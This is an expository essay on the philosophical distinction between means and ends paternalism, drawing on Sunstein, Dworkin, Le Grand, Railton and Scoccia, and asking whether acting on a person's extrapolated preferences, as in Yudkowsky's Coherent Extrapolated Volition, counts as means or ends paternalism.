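# Means Paternalism, Ends Paternalism and Extrapolated Preferences

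## What means paternalism and ends paternalism are

Paternalism is influencing or replacing a person's choice for that person's own good, because one doubts that the choice will serve it. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress acts paternalistically, and so does a legislature that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over when such conduct is permissible, and behavioral economists have joined them in the last few decades. Much of the recent argument concerns the distinction between means paternalism and ends paternalism. Means paternalists accept a person's aims and correct only how the person pursues them, while ends paternalists judge the aims themselves mistaken and substitute different ones. Several of paternalism's best-known recent defenders defend only means paternalism. It is less clear how to classify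 a helper who acts on what a person would want if better informed, clearer-headed or wiser, when this differs from what the person wants now.

### Paternalism without coercion

Older definitions of paternalism required interference. Gerald Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism* (2002), gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the actor does it only because it will supposedly improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. Dworkin concedes that interference is the hardest condition to pin down. For example, a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal clearly means to protect him from himself, but it is hard to name a liberty he has lost.

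Nudges are also hard to reconcile with the condition that paternalism interferes with liberty. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts behavior without forbidding anything or changing incentives much, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. The political philosopher Bart Engelen (2018), in *Paternalism Revisited*, notes that highlighting the healthy dishes on a menu can be paternalistic though it violates nobody's liberty, and that a subsidy for a worthy activity widens people's options. But if the definition requires neither interference nor a lack of consent, only the wish to do people good is left, which is plain beneficence and would include giving someone a birthday present.

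Paternalism involves distrust of people's choices, which the birthday present lacks. In *The Storrs Lectures* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a working definition of a paternalistic government as one that does not believe people's choices will promote their welfare and takes steps to influence or alter those choices for their own good. The lectures deal only with governments, but the definition fits employers, doctors and friends equally well. It also covers many methods. Automatic enrollment changes outcomes without changing people's actions or beliefs, since it works on those who do nothing. A fine changes what people do and can leave their beliefs untouched. A factual campaign works on beliefs, and a frightening picture on a cigarette pack works on preferences. Sunstein suspects that opponents of paternalism will find attempts to change preferences especially insidious, unless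 those attempts consist of truthful information.

Truthful information is the usual example of help that is not paternalistic. In *Future Imperfect*, the economist Julian Le Grand (2018) explains that supplying a missing fact leaves the other person to judge, whereas forcibly preventing an act replaces that person's judgment. This exemption is limited, because someone can mislead or steer others by choosing which facts to supply. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe accordingly counts interference with a person's decision-making as paternalism, alongside limits on liberty. He includes withholding information, deliberate misinformation and manipulation generally.

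Another form of paternalism without coercion is doing something other than what a person asked for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The helper knows it is in box B. Telling Fred this, or letting him look inside the boxes, would inform him and leave the decision with him. The helper could also hand him box B, or destroy box A. Handing over box B forces nothing on Fred and will probably delight him. It is still paternalistic, because the helper acts on a reading of what Fred wants instead of on his request, and does so because the request seemed unlikely to get him what he wants.

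A related but milder idea is the "choice engine" in Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), a personalized AI system that would help consumers overcome poor information and behavioral biases while leaving the choice to them. Sunstein adds that self-interested actors could use the same systems to exploit those biases, and he wants legal safeguards against such exploitation.

### The GPS and the coercive GPS

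In this debate, a person's ends are the things they value for their own sake, together with how much weight they give each one relative to the others. Two car buyers who both care about running costs and acceleration can therefore have different ends, if one would give up a lot of acceleration to save a little money and the other would not.

Sunstein's model for means paternalism is a GPS. The driver chooses the destination and the device supplies a route. Drivers are free to ignore the route, though they know that doing so may well defeat their own purpose. Similarly, suppose that car buyers want a sensible trade-off between the purchase price and years of fuel bills, but don't think about the fuel bills at the dealership. A means paternalist would accept their goal and take steps to get them to consider all the costs when they buy.

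Means paternalism can be coercive. Sunstein also imagines a GPS that forces the car to take the best route, and treats it as the model and the test for compulsion that serves a person's own ends. He does not find it wholly attractive, since some drivers enjoy certain scenery or feel nostalgic about a longer road, and the device doesn't account for these ends. With an ordinary GPS the omission hardly matters, because drivers can ignore the directions. But when the device controls the steering, leaving out some of a driver's ends is enough to override them, even if nobody intends it.

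An ends paternalist disagrees with people about what their goals should be. Sunstein's main example is longevity. Some people knowingly risk their health for reasons they consider good and sufficient, and the ends paternalist still steers them toward a long life. Another ends paternalist might forbid some sexual activity as inconsistent with people's well-being, whatever they themselves think. In *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, a popular version of the argument, Sunstein writes that ends paternalism obviously raises the more serious objections, because means paternalism is designed to let people end up with what they actually want. Whether the distinction deserves that much moral weight is a separate question from how to draw it.

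Sunstein combines this distinction with another, between soft and hard paternalism. Hard paternalism imposes material burdens on a choice, such as a fine or a prison term. Soft paternalism influences the choice without them. He prefers to think of a continuum from a nominal charge to a severe criminal ban, and he allows that a gruesome warning can impose a psychological burden heavy enough to move it toward the hard end. To classify policies, though, he uses the four combinations of the two distinctions and gives one example of each.

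| | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft paternalism** | Fuel-economy labels | Automatic enrollment in a particular political party |
| **Hard paternalism** | Fuel-economy standards | Criminal ban on same-sex relations |

The rows differ in how hard it is for a person to choose otherwise, and the columns differ in whose ends the measure serves, so a measure's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other. Suppose a voter whom officials have enrolled in a party can leave it with one form and five minutes. The officials have still picked a political allegiance the voter never expressed, and the easy exit does not make that choice serve the voter's own ends. Fuel-economy standards are the reverse case. The Obama administration's rules required the average new car to exceed 50 miles per gallon by 2025, and most of the expected benefit was money that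 drivers would save on gas. (The part of the case that rested on cleaner air was not paternalistic, since it concerned harm to others.) Buyers could already get efficient cars but often did not. If they passed them up because they overlooked a cost they do care about, the mandate uses compulsion to serve an end they already have.

Sunstein advises using soft means paternalism, such as labels, unless strong evidence on costs and benefits supports something more aggressive, and avoiding ends paternalism altogether. This advice assumes that one can tell whether a measure is means or ends paternalism, but his own leading example of soft means paternalism shows that this can be difficult.

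### The fuel-economy label

Sunstein concludes that even a label that only gives information, such as a new car's fuel cost over one year or five, involves a degree of paternalism about ends as well as means. Buyers want to save money, and the label helps them do it. But they also care about acceleration, stylishness and what Sunstein calls coolness, and the government did not require labels for those. It required one for fuel economy in order to draw buyers' attention to it.

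Letter grades would have influenced buyers more strongly. The government once proposed grading cars "A" or "B" for fuel economy but decided not to require it, partly because buyers might have thought the letter rated the whole car. Sunstein's point is that a vivid grade on one feature, when innumerable others are ungraded, draws more attention to that feature, even among buyers who understand the grade perfectly. The grade doesn't give buyers a new end, but it may change how much weight they give fuel economy relative to everything else. Since an end includes its weight, that would be a small change in their ends.

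To describe a case with no such push, Sunstein uses what he calls a little science fiction. He imagines a government that has direct access to all of a person's concerns and supplies accurate information about every one of them. This would affect only means and would not be paternalistic at all. Real disclosure is selective, so it falls short of this, with one exception. If people lack information about fuel costs but already have what they need about the car's other features, telling them the fuel costs corrects an imbalance. Sunstein thinks it hardly self-evident that this is true of fuel economy.

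Where people already care about the feature on display, as they do about money, Sunstein considers the paternalism mainly about means and the intrusion on ends modest, perhaps incidental. This seems right for a sticker on a car window. But it means a helper can accept all of a person's ends and still alter them by making some seem more important than they did. Sunstein also has deeper doubts about the distinction, which concern how generally one describes an end and when one consults the person.

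### Older names for the distinction

Dworkin makes nearly the same distinction between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their ends. If a person really prefers safety to convenience, the weak paternalist may force them to wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist holds that ends can also be mistaken, confused or irrational, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really prefer the wind in their hair to greater safety. The weak paternalist interferes with mistakes about facts but not with mistakes about values, and so may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

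The shorthand is useful but does not exactly match the distinction between means and ends. In *Government Paternalism* (2015), Le Grand and Bill New trace people's failures to limited technical ability, limited imagination or experience, limited willpower and limited objectivity. A smoker who knows the odds and gives in anyway has made no mistake about the facts, yet Le Grand and New count weakness of will as a failure in pursuing the smoker's own ends. Dworkin's strong paternalism also covers ends that are merely confused, which are the ends one would most expect clearer thinking to change.

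Le Grand and New sort paternalism by four pairs of terms (soft and hard, means and ends, volitional and critical, legal and moral), and their argument depends on the distinction between means and ends. They call an intervention paternalistic if it is intended to address a person's failure of judgment and to further that person's own good. It is means-related if the government accepts the person's own conception of the good life and corrects mistakes in pursuing it, and ends-related if the government replaces that conception with its own.

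Le Grand considers Jane, an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. If she underestimates the risk of lung cancer, the government should inform her and let her decide. If she simply gives less weight to her later years, that is her preference, and the government has no reason to call it wrong. Le Grand does see grounds for intervention in a third case. An 18-year-old can hardly imagine life at 65 with a serious disease, so Jane may misjudge how bad it would be for her even if she knows the odds. The second and third cases may look alike from outside, because in both Jane knows the odds and buys the cigarettes.

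The same measure can also be means paternalism for some people and ends paternalism for others. Le Grand and New class seatbelt laws as means paternalism. Engelen objects that these laws fit the description of ends paternalism as well or better, since part of their purpose is to change the minds of people who prefer recklessness to safety. On Dworkin's conditional wording, whether a seatbelt law respects a driver's ends depends on whether that driver really prefers safety to convenience, and a law that binds everyone will bind drivers of both kinds.

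### Mill's bridge and the two meanings of "soft"

The most famous example in this literature predates all of these terms and comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill says a bystander may seize the person and turn them back without truly infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river." When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the person can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk, so the bystander may warn them but not use force. He makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

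Later writers have used the bridge to illustrate two distinctions. Engelen uses it to explain the distinction between means and ends paternalism, which Le Grand and New rely on. A means paternalist would stop someone who wants to reach the other side safely, because they have chosen a bad means. Someone who has come to the bridge to die has made no such mistake, so only an ends paternalist would stop them. Dworkin uses the bridge to explain soft and hard paternalism, terms he defines differently from Sunstein. A soft paternalist may hold the walker back only to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and know the danger, and must then let an informed suicide proceed. A hard paternalist would sometimes prevent even an informed suicide.

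"Soft" has two meanings. Philosophers, including Dworkin, mostly use it for interference with choices that are not fully voluntary or informed. Economists mostly use it, as Sunstein does, for influence that puts little burden on the chooser. An intervention can easily be soft in one sense and hard in the other. Seizing a walker who doesn't know of the danger ahead is soft in the philosophers' sense but hard in the economists', because it uses force. A default that steers a well-informed, deliberate gambler away from the casino is soft in the economists' sense but hard in the philosophers'. Engelen observes that nudges can be soft in both senses, because they impose little burden and tend to work on choices that habit and bias were already shaping. That may be why the ambiguity so often goes unnoticed. This report uses "soft" and "hard" in the economists' sense from here on.

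### Extrapolated preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge, clearer thought or longer reflection. The idealized self is the imagined version of the person under those conditions. Fred with his two boxes is the simplest case, because he would want box B if he knew one more fact. The case for nudging already uses this idea. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, as Le Grand quotes them, give authority to the preferences people would have with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

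Yudkowsky carries it much further. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the extrapolated volition of humankind, which he describes as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and also "had grown up farther together". In a harder version of his example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and is asked how to design one. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize the person he would become.

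Giving Fred box B is like the GPS, because it helps him get the diamond he already wanted. But an educated Fred may want things that today's Fred neither wants nor would understand. Either could be what Fred would want if he knew more. If means paternalism is the acceptable kind, does acting on extrapolated preferences count as means paternalism?

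## The view that extrapolation only corrects means

On one view, extrapolation only corrects means. People mostly choose things for what they expect to get from them, and when that expectation is false, the choice doesn't get them what they wanted. Asking what they would want if they knew better is then just a way to find the choice that would have worked. As with the GPS, the person sets the destination and the helper knows the route better. Fred's case supports this view most clearly.

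### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while his wrong guess leads him to pick box A. A helper who respects that volition has some options besides informing Fred or handing him the other box. For example, the helper could quietly move the diamond into box A, so that Fred gets both the box he asked for and the thing he wanted. What the helper can't do, in Yudkowsky's view, is hand over the empty box and call that helping. He gives four reasons:

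- Box A will disappoint Fred, and box B would have made him happier.
- If Fred gets box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. If he gets box B, he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted the box containing the diamond, and chose box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

All four are true of Fred, which is partly why the example is so convincing. But in other cases some can be true without the others, and only the appeal to what Fred wanted all along directly shows that the helper is correcting means.

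Making someone happier doesn't always serve her ends. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Sunstein describes a professional tennis player who gets little fun from the game and plays to find out how good she can become. Steering her into a more enjoyable career might make her happier, but only by overriding her end. Hindsight is an unreliable guide to people's ends for a different reason. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein imagines a woman called Mary whose health insurance is chosen by default. If enrolled in the cheap Bronze plan, she would like it and have no interest in switching, but she would also like the expensive Gold plan if enrolled in that instead. So we can't infer from her later satisfaction which plan served an end she already had.

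The test in extrapolation is what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. That choice agrees with what he wanted all along as long as the knowledge changes only his belief about the diamond's location. Let *u* be the value he places on each outcome and *p* the probabilities he assigns to the outcomes of each box. He picks the box with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Say a diamond is worth 1 to him, an empty box is worth 0, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. Box A then scores 0.7 and box B scores 0.3. Replacing *p* with the true probabilities gives box A a score of 0 and box B a score of 1, so his choice changes even though *u* stays the same.

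On the view that extrapolation only corrects means, the helper in every extrapolation replaces *p* with something more accurate, fixes any mistakes in the calculation, and leaves *u* alone.

### The economists' version

The economist Douglas Bernheim gives a very similar example. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, both closed. She looked inside them once, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas, her favorite, so she picks it. If she looked again, she would pick the red box, because she likes apples better than pears.

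Bernheim calls Norma's choice between boxes an indirect judgment, since she cares about the boxes only for what is in them. Her ranking of the fruits is a direct judgment, which is about outcomes she cares about for their own sake. (He later allows that she may want fruit only for the satisfaction it brings, which would make her choice of fruit an indirect judgment too, though a reliable one if she knows what each fruit is like.) He argues that behavioral economics gives ample reason to doubt some indirect judgments and no reason to doubt direct ones. When a researcher claims that people like something "too much", Bernheim thinks this is usually either a finding about an indirect judgment or a mere difference of opinion about the good life.

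Norma's case is slightly harder than Fred's because nobody can give her bananas. A helper has to know how she ranks the available fruits, not only that she wants bananas. Real choices nearly always require this kind of ranking, so the definition of an end has to include its weight against other ends.

Sunstein connects Bernheim's distinction to means paternalism. He thinks that inertia, unrealistic optimism and limited attention almost always lead to mistakes about means, and that warnings, reminders and default rules almost always help people choose better ones. He has reservations about how to tell direct judgments from indirect ones, since the answer depends on how broadly one describes a person's goal. But if he is right about the typical case, behavioral economists have been correcting indirect judgments all along, often describing this in terms of extrapolated preferences.

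*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003) gives the standard formulation. It concerns decisions that people would revise if they were fully informed, could think without limit and never lacked self-control. The idealized self is the same person with these three deficits removed. Fred lacks information. The same article illustrates limited cognitive ability with a chess novice, who loses to an experienced player because of inferior moves that some helpful hints could improve. The novice already wants to win, and the hints help with how to do it without adding a new reason to play.

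Self-control is less straightforward. Sunstein describes a smoker, Ted, who wishes he had never started but can't quit. Frightening pictures on cigarette packs finally get him to stop, and he is glad. Sunstein thinks such cases can count among those in which a nudge satisfies a preference the person already had. This works if Ted's end is to quit and his craving is an obstacle to it. But Ted also wants the cigarette, and no false belief explains why he lights it. Sunstein argues that people regard their own lapses as a problem. He asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control issue, and 70% said they did. He calls this test preliminary, and the question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue. Even taken at face value, the result shows only that people recognize a conflict in themselves, not which of the conflicting wants is their end.

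Retirement savings provide better evidence for the means view. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein 2003) describes a study in which Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their latest pension statements. They showed each employee the range of retirement incomes to expect from three portfolios, labeled A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the others mimicked the average and median choices of their colleagues. The employees didn't know which was which. On average they rated the median portfolio significantly higher than their own, and only 20% preferred their own to the median. Like Norma, they had in effect chosen a closed box and then liked the contents of another better. The researchers did nothing to change how much anyone valued money or security. But the employees saw only the expected incomes, so someone who had avoided tobacco stocks on principle would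 have had no way to express that.

### Informed choosers as a guide

In their later book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say that the aim is to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". The passage, which *Libertarian Paternalism: Taking Econs Seriously* reproduces, then gives the 2003 standard, with full attention added to the list. These tests differ because the first uses the person's own judgment and the second uses that of an idealized self. In Fred's case, they give the same result once he has looked in the boxes. Until then, he judges that he is better off with box A.

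Sunstein acknowledges this ambiguity and deals with it by sorting cases. In the easy ones, people have a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose weight, and she learns something she didn't know from the calorie labels on menus. Edna thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it, until the university enrolls her automatically. All three are glad of the help. Edna's case is the closest to receiving box B, since the university does what she had failed to do herself, but she can still opt out.

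The economist Robert Sugden objects that appealing to hidden preferences is plainly paternalistic. Sunstein accepts the label. A GPS is paternalistic, he says, because it purports to know better than you do how to get where you are going. He thinks it still respects people's ends, and that the "as judged by themselves" test is meant to constrain paternalism, not to show that there is none.

In the hard cases, like Mary's insurance, people have no clear preference until someone nudges them. Sunstein suggests either asking directly what would be good for them or looking at what informed, active choosers typically select. His 2020 article spells out the second method, which starts from choices people make when they are well informed and attentive. Sunstein would favor active choices over passive ones that may reflect inertia, and set aside choices distorted by optimism or by giving extra weight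 to the present. Because this method uses the choices of real people who already meet some of the conditions, nobody has to simulate an idealized Mary.

This is practical, but it relies on other people's ends rather than the person's own. If most well-informed people in Mary's situation pick the Gold plan, that is evidence about Mary only to the extent that she shares their ends. She might care less about security than they do and more about having cash now. Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't depend on any such similarity, because he applies the information to his own wants. Sunstein notes that reasonable people weigh goods differently, which is one of his reasons for caution.

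### A government with direct access

Sunstein's science-fiction government avoids this difficulty because it knows all of a person's concerns and gives that person accurate information about each one. Sunstein says it would act only on means and would not be paternalistic.

This government knows the person's concerns and the relevant facts, which is most of what an ideal extrapolator would need. Yudkowsky's procedure uses knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and other facts such as which box holds the diamond. The government passes the facts on and lets the person decide, whereas the extrapolator works out what the person would decide and may then act on the result.

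So Sunstein's verdict carries over only in part. Handing Fred box B is paternalistic, even if informing him would not have been. The claim about means is more likely to hold. If full information would lead Fred to choose box B, and information works only on means, then box B is the choice that serves the ends he already has. Giving him box B directly achieves the same result, but it is riskier. If the government misreads someone's concerns when deciding what to tell them, they receive some useless facts they can ignore, whereas an extrapolator's mistake directly changes what they get.

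The wording of the thought experiment also limits what it shows. The government tells people about everything that concerns them, so their present concerns determine what they hear. They might never hear about something they would have come to care about if they had known it existed. Sunstein's example therefore supports the means view only for information relevant to people's existing concerns.

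### Conly and coercion

Telling people the facts doesn't always change what they believe. Sunstein describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues, who asked people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then told participants the average risk for people like them and asked again. Participants revised their estimates more readily when the news was good than when it was bad. In another study he cites, smokers tended to believe that their own risk was lower than the average smoker's, though they did not underestimate the risks to smokers in general. Real people may therefore carry on as before after hearing bad news that an idealized self would, by definition, take in.

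The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks facts like these support compulsion. Her *Against Autonomy* (2013) argues that coercive paternalism, including bans, is justified because it can respect people's actual values while preventing choices that defeat them. She thinks people often know what they want but are unsure how to get it. According to Sunstein's summary in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, she holds that a measure is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its costs, and that freedom of choice is not a general trump card against it.

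Sunstein is much more cautious about coercion, but he agrees that it can be means paternalism. One of his examples, for which he cites Conly, is a ban on trans fats, provided that the ban fits with people's ends. This is a favorable case because hardly anyone wants trans fat for its own sake. People want food that tastes good and doesn't give them heart disease, and a ban may reduce their risk of heart disease with little loss of taste. He treats workplace safety rules similarly, since they protect workers who are unrealistically optimistic about accidents. But if another worker understands the danger and wants the extra pay, the same rule overrides one of that worker's ends.

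Conly's argument helps the view that extrapolation only corrects means by separating it from the question of who acts. If even a ban can leave people's ends intact, then surely giving someone box B without being asked can too. But an informed person can object that the helper has misunderstood what they want, and a helper who acts without asking misses this useful evidence about the person's ends.

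### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

This view draws on an older idea in moral philosophy, that what is good for a person is what they would want if they were properly informed. Henry Sidgwick, in the 19th century, considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully imagined what each would be like. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and logic. These are informed-desire theories, and Peter Railton develops a particularly careful one in *Moral Realism* (1986).

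Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no defects in reasoning about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. He does not ask what A+ wants for itself, because A+ is in a very different position. A+ has no use for more information, for example, but might well want A to seek some.

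In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and get over his malaise, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus can see this. He can also see that clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with his homesickness, and he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. According to Railton, drinking them is in Lonnie's interest because of the facts about his body and situation that lead Lonnie-Plus to want this.

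Railton's account of Lonnie fits the means view well. His recipe improves only what Lonnie knows, how well he can imagine it and how well he reasons about means. It doesn't directly give Lonnie-Plus different values. Lonnie already wanted to feel better, and the clear fluids serve that end. Railton also supposes that if Lonnie learned what the milk would do, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it.

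Still, Lonnie's case is slightly less clear-cut than Fred's. Box A was worth nothing to Fred without the diamond, but milk offers Lonnie some comfort just by being familiar. The advice to avoid it counts as a correction of means only if that comfort matters less to him than getting well, which is very probably true of a dehydrated man with an upset stomach. Lonnie-Plus therefore has to judge correctly how much each matters to Lonnie, as well as get the medical facts right.

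In Railton's continuation of the story, nobody helps Lonnie. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to see a sign for 7-Up, buys some and gradually recovers. After several trips like this he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they work. Railton thinks that trial and error often moves people's wants toward their interests in this way, though unreliably. This gives the means view some support, because it suggests that the person would reach the same correction alone, given time. Railton is explaining what it is for something to be good for Lonnie, not arguing for intervention, and one can accept the explanation while thinking that nobody has the right to take away his milk.

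### Where the argument succeeds

Fred, Norma and Lonnie each choose as they do because of a false belief about a fact, and each would agree to the correction as soon as they heard the truth. The argument succeeds when both conditions hold, because the false belief shows that the error is in the means, and the ready agreement confirms that the helper has understood the end. If Fred looked in both boxes and still asked for box A because he liked the box, the helper would have been wrong about his end.

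Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. The distance is short when they would readily agree. He thinks that people helping one another in everyday life should stay within a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Correcting even a plain factual error can exceed this limit. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled. Conly's bans also exceed the limit when they bind people who have heard the facts and aren't persuaded.

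One could extend the argument one step at a time. Railton observes that we can usually say how someone's desires would change if they learned one particular thing, and that a large change in belief can consist of many small ones. If the order of the changes makes no difference, which he admits is a big "if", then perhaps we can follow the steps from A to A+. Fred, for example, would learn about the boxes, then about diamonds, and eventually about everything.

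Extrapolation only corrects means if Fred's ends stay fixed while his knowledge and reasoning improve. In the notation above, *p* may change freely, but *u*, including its weights, must stay the same. The boxes example is evidence that his ends stay fixed only at the first step, where he learns one fact, which bears only on where the diamond is. Railton's own observations count against the assumption that they stay fixed throughout. He notes that people with markedly different desires about careers or styles of life typically also have markedly different beliefs, and that their desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If learning more changes what people value for its own sake, a helper could correct all of Fred's factual errors and end up serving ends he doesn't have.

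## The view that extrapolation replaces a person's ends

The philosopher Danny Scoccia would call that helper an ends paternalist. In *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018), he defines means paternalism by the ends a person actually has at the time, not those the person would have under better conditions or will probably have later. Suppose years of education would turn Fred into someone who loves music and finds diamonds dull. A helper who gives today's Fred a piano instead of a diamond is replacing his end, even if the educated Fred would approve.

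### Actual, current ends

On this definition, it takes only a few steps to classify extrapolation:

1. Means paternalism serves the ends a person has now, with the weights the person gives them now.
2. An extrapolator asks what an idealized self would choose.
3. If the idealized self has the same ends and weights as the actual person, it can choose differently only because it knows more or reasons better. Acting on its choice corrects means.
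4. If it has different ends or weights, and chooses differently because of them, acting on its choice serves ends the person doesn't have at the expense of ends the person does have.
5. Putting other ends in place of a person's own is ends paternalism.

So extrapolation is not always ends paternalism, but a small difference in how the idealized self weighs the person's ends is enough to make it so. An idealized self that also cares about health and pleasure, but gives health slightly more weight than the person does, may choose a different lunch.

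An end that a person would hold after learning more is not yet one of their ends, even though they are the one who would hold it. Similarly, a woman who would speak Portuguese if she had grown up in Lisbon doesn't speak it, and it would be odd to write to her in Portuguese as if it were her language.

There is a good reason to count only the ends a person actually has, though doing so may look like winning by definition. An official might believe that the best life is a devout one, and so also believe that anyone wise enough would choose devotion. If hypothetical ends counted, the official could force people to attend church and call it means paternalism. Nearly everyone who thinks other people's ends are mistaken could do the same, because calling an end mistaken is almost the same as saying that a wiser person would not have it. The distinction between means and ends paternalism would then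 exclude very little. A defender of extrapolation can answer that the official is wrong about what wise people want. The defender may be right, but the two are then arguing about which ends are worth having, which means paternalists hoped to avoid.

### A person's good and a person's conception of it

The idealized self may still be right about what is good for the person. Scoccia distinguishes a person's good from their conception of the good, which consists of all their present ends, ranked by how important each is to them. A miser may be mistaken to care so much about his savings. Spending them on his comfort might well be good for him, but it would not help him pursue his own ends.

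The distinction matters for theories like Railton's, which explain a person's good by what a fully informed version of the person would want for them. One can accept such a theory and still agree with Scoccia. If Railton is right, an extrapolator who overrides someone's present ends may be giving that person what is good for them, but this is still ends paternalism, because the extrapolator is acting against the person's own conception of their good.

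Scoccia also holds a principle of deference, which says that we should defer to other people's conceptions of the good when we act for their sake. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a keen angler gets him fishing tackle, even if she thinks his life would be richer if he took up reading. The principle would be empty if she could satisfy it by following the preferences he would have after ten years of reading.

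Scoccia's most provocative claim is that measures to change the habits of smokers and overeaters impose the value of prudence, meaning a proper concern for one's own future. These measures are standard examples of means paternalism, because hardly anyone wants to be ill. Smokers value their health, but some care much more about this year than about their seventies, and they act on that weighting when they smoke. Steering them away from cigarettes makes them act as if they cared more about their later years than they do.

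This is easy to miss because prudence can seem to be part of thinking clearly instead of one value among others. Le Grand's Jane, a smoker who gives less weight to her later years, makes no error of fact or logic. Le Grand would let her keep smoking, but an idealized self defined as prudent would not. Scoccia's claim is much less convincing about smokers who want to quit but give in each time a cigarette is near, since they already value prudence at least some of the time.

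### Regret, and the wish to make one's own mistakes

Smokers often come to regret smoking, but Scoccia argues that this doesn't show that smoking was against their values all along. Consider a woman of 60 with damaged lungs who wishes she had never started. She may always have cared about her sixties but misjudged what they would be like, or she may have cared little about them at 20 and care now because they have arrived. She would feel the same regret either way, so it can't prove that her younger self held her later values.

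Later approval is no better as evidence. In one of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving and uses his commute to call friends and do business. Vivid warnings lead him to stop, and he is glad, and now can't imagine why anyone would do it. If he learned the true risk from the warnings, they corrected his means, but if they frightened him into caring more about safety than he did before, they changed his ends, and his gladness comes from the new ones. Sunstein accepts that cases like Jonathan's raise the question of whether to consult the preferences people had before the nudge or the ones they have after it. Under Scoccia's definition, the earlier preferences are the ones to consult.

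Scoccia also points out that wanting to make one's own mistakes can be one of a person's ends. Many people would rather find their own way around a new city than follow a guide, or raise their children by their own judgment than by a manual, even though they know they will get some things wrong. A helper who prevents the mistakes gives these people better results but defeats something they value for its own sake. The coercive GPS goes wrong in the same way, overriding drivers' ends by leaving some of them out. An extrapolator is especially likely to leave out this end, because an idealized self with full knowledge has no mistakes left to make. Railton's version can avoid the problem, since he asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want. The answer could be "to work it out alone", in which case the helper should often do nothing.

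### The rational agent inside the shell

Scoccia's argument assumes that an idealized self has definite ends, which a helper could compare with the person's present ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question even that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and find it throughout behavioral economics, including in Sunstein and Thaler's formula about full information, unlimited thought and complete self-control.

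They begin with choices that depend on things that shouldn't matter. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then asked what price they would sell it back for. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another study, workers picked a snack that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch, even for snacks arriving at the same time of day. Both patterns are clearly irrational in some way, but we can't tell from that whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the mistake, or whether the workers really prefer apples or Mars bars.

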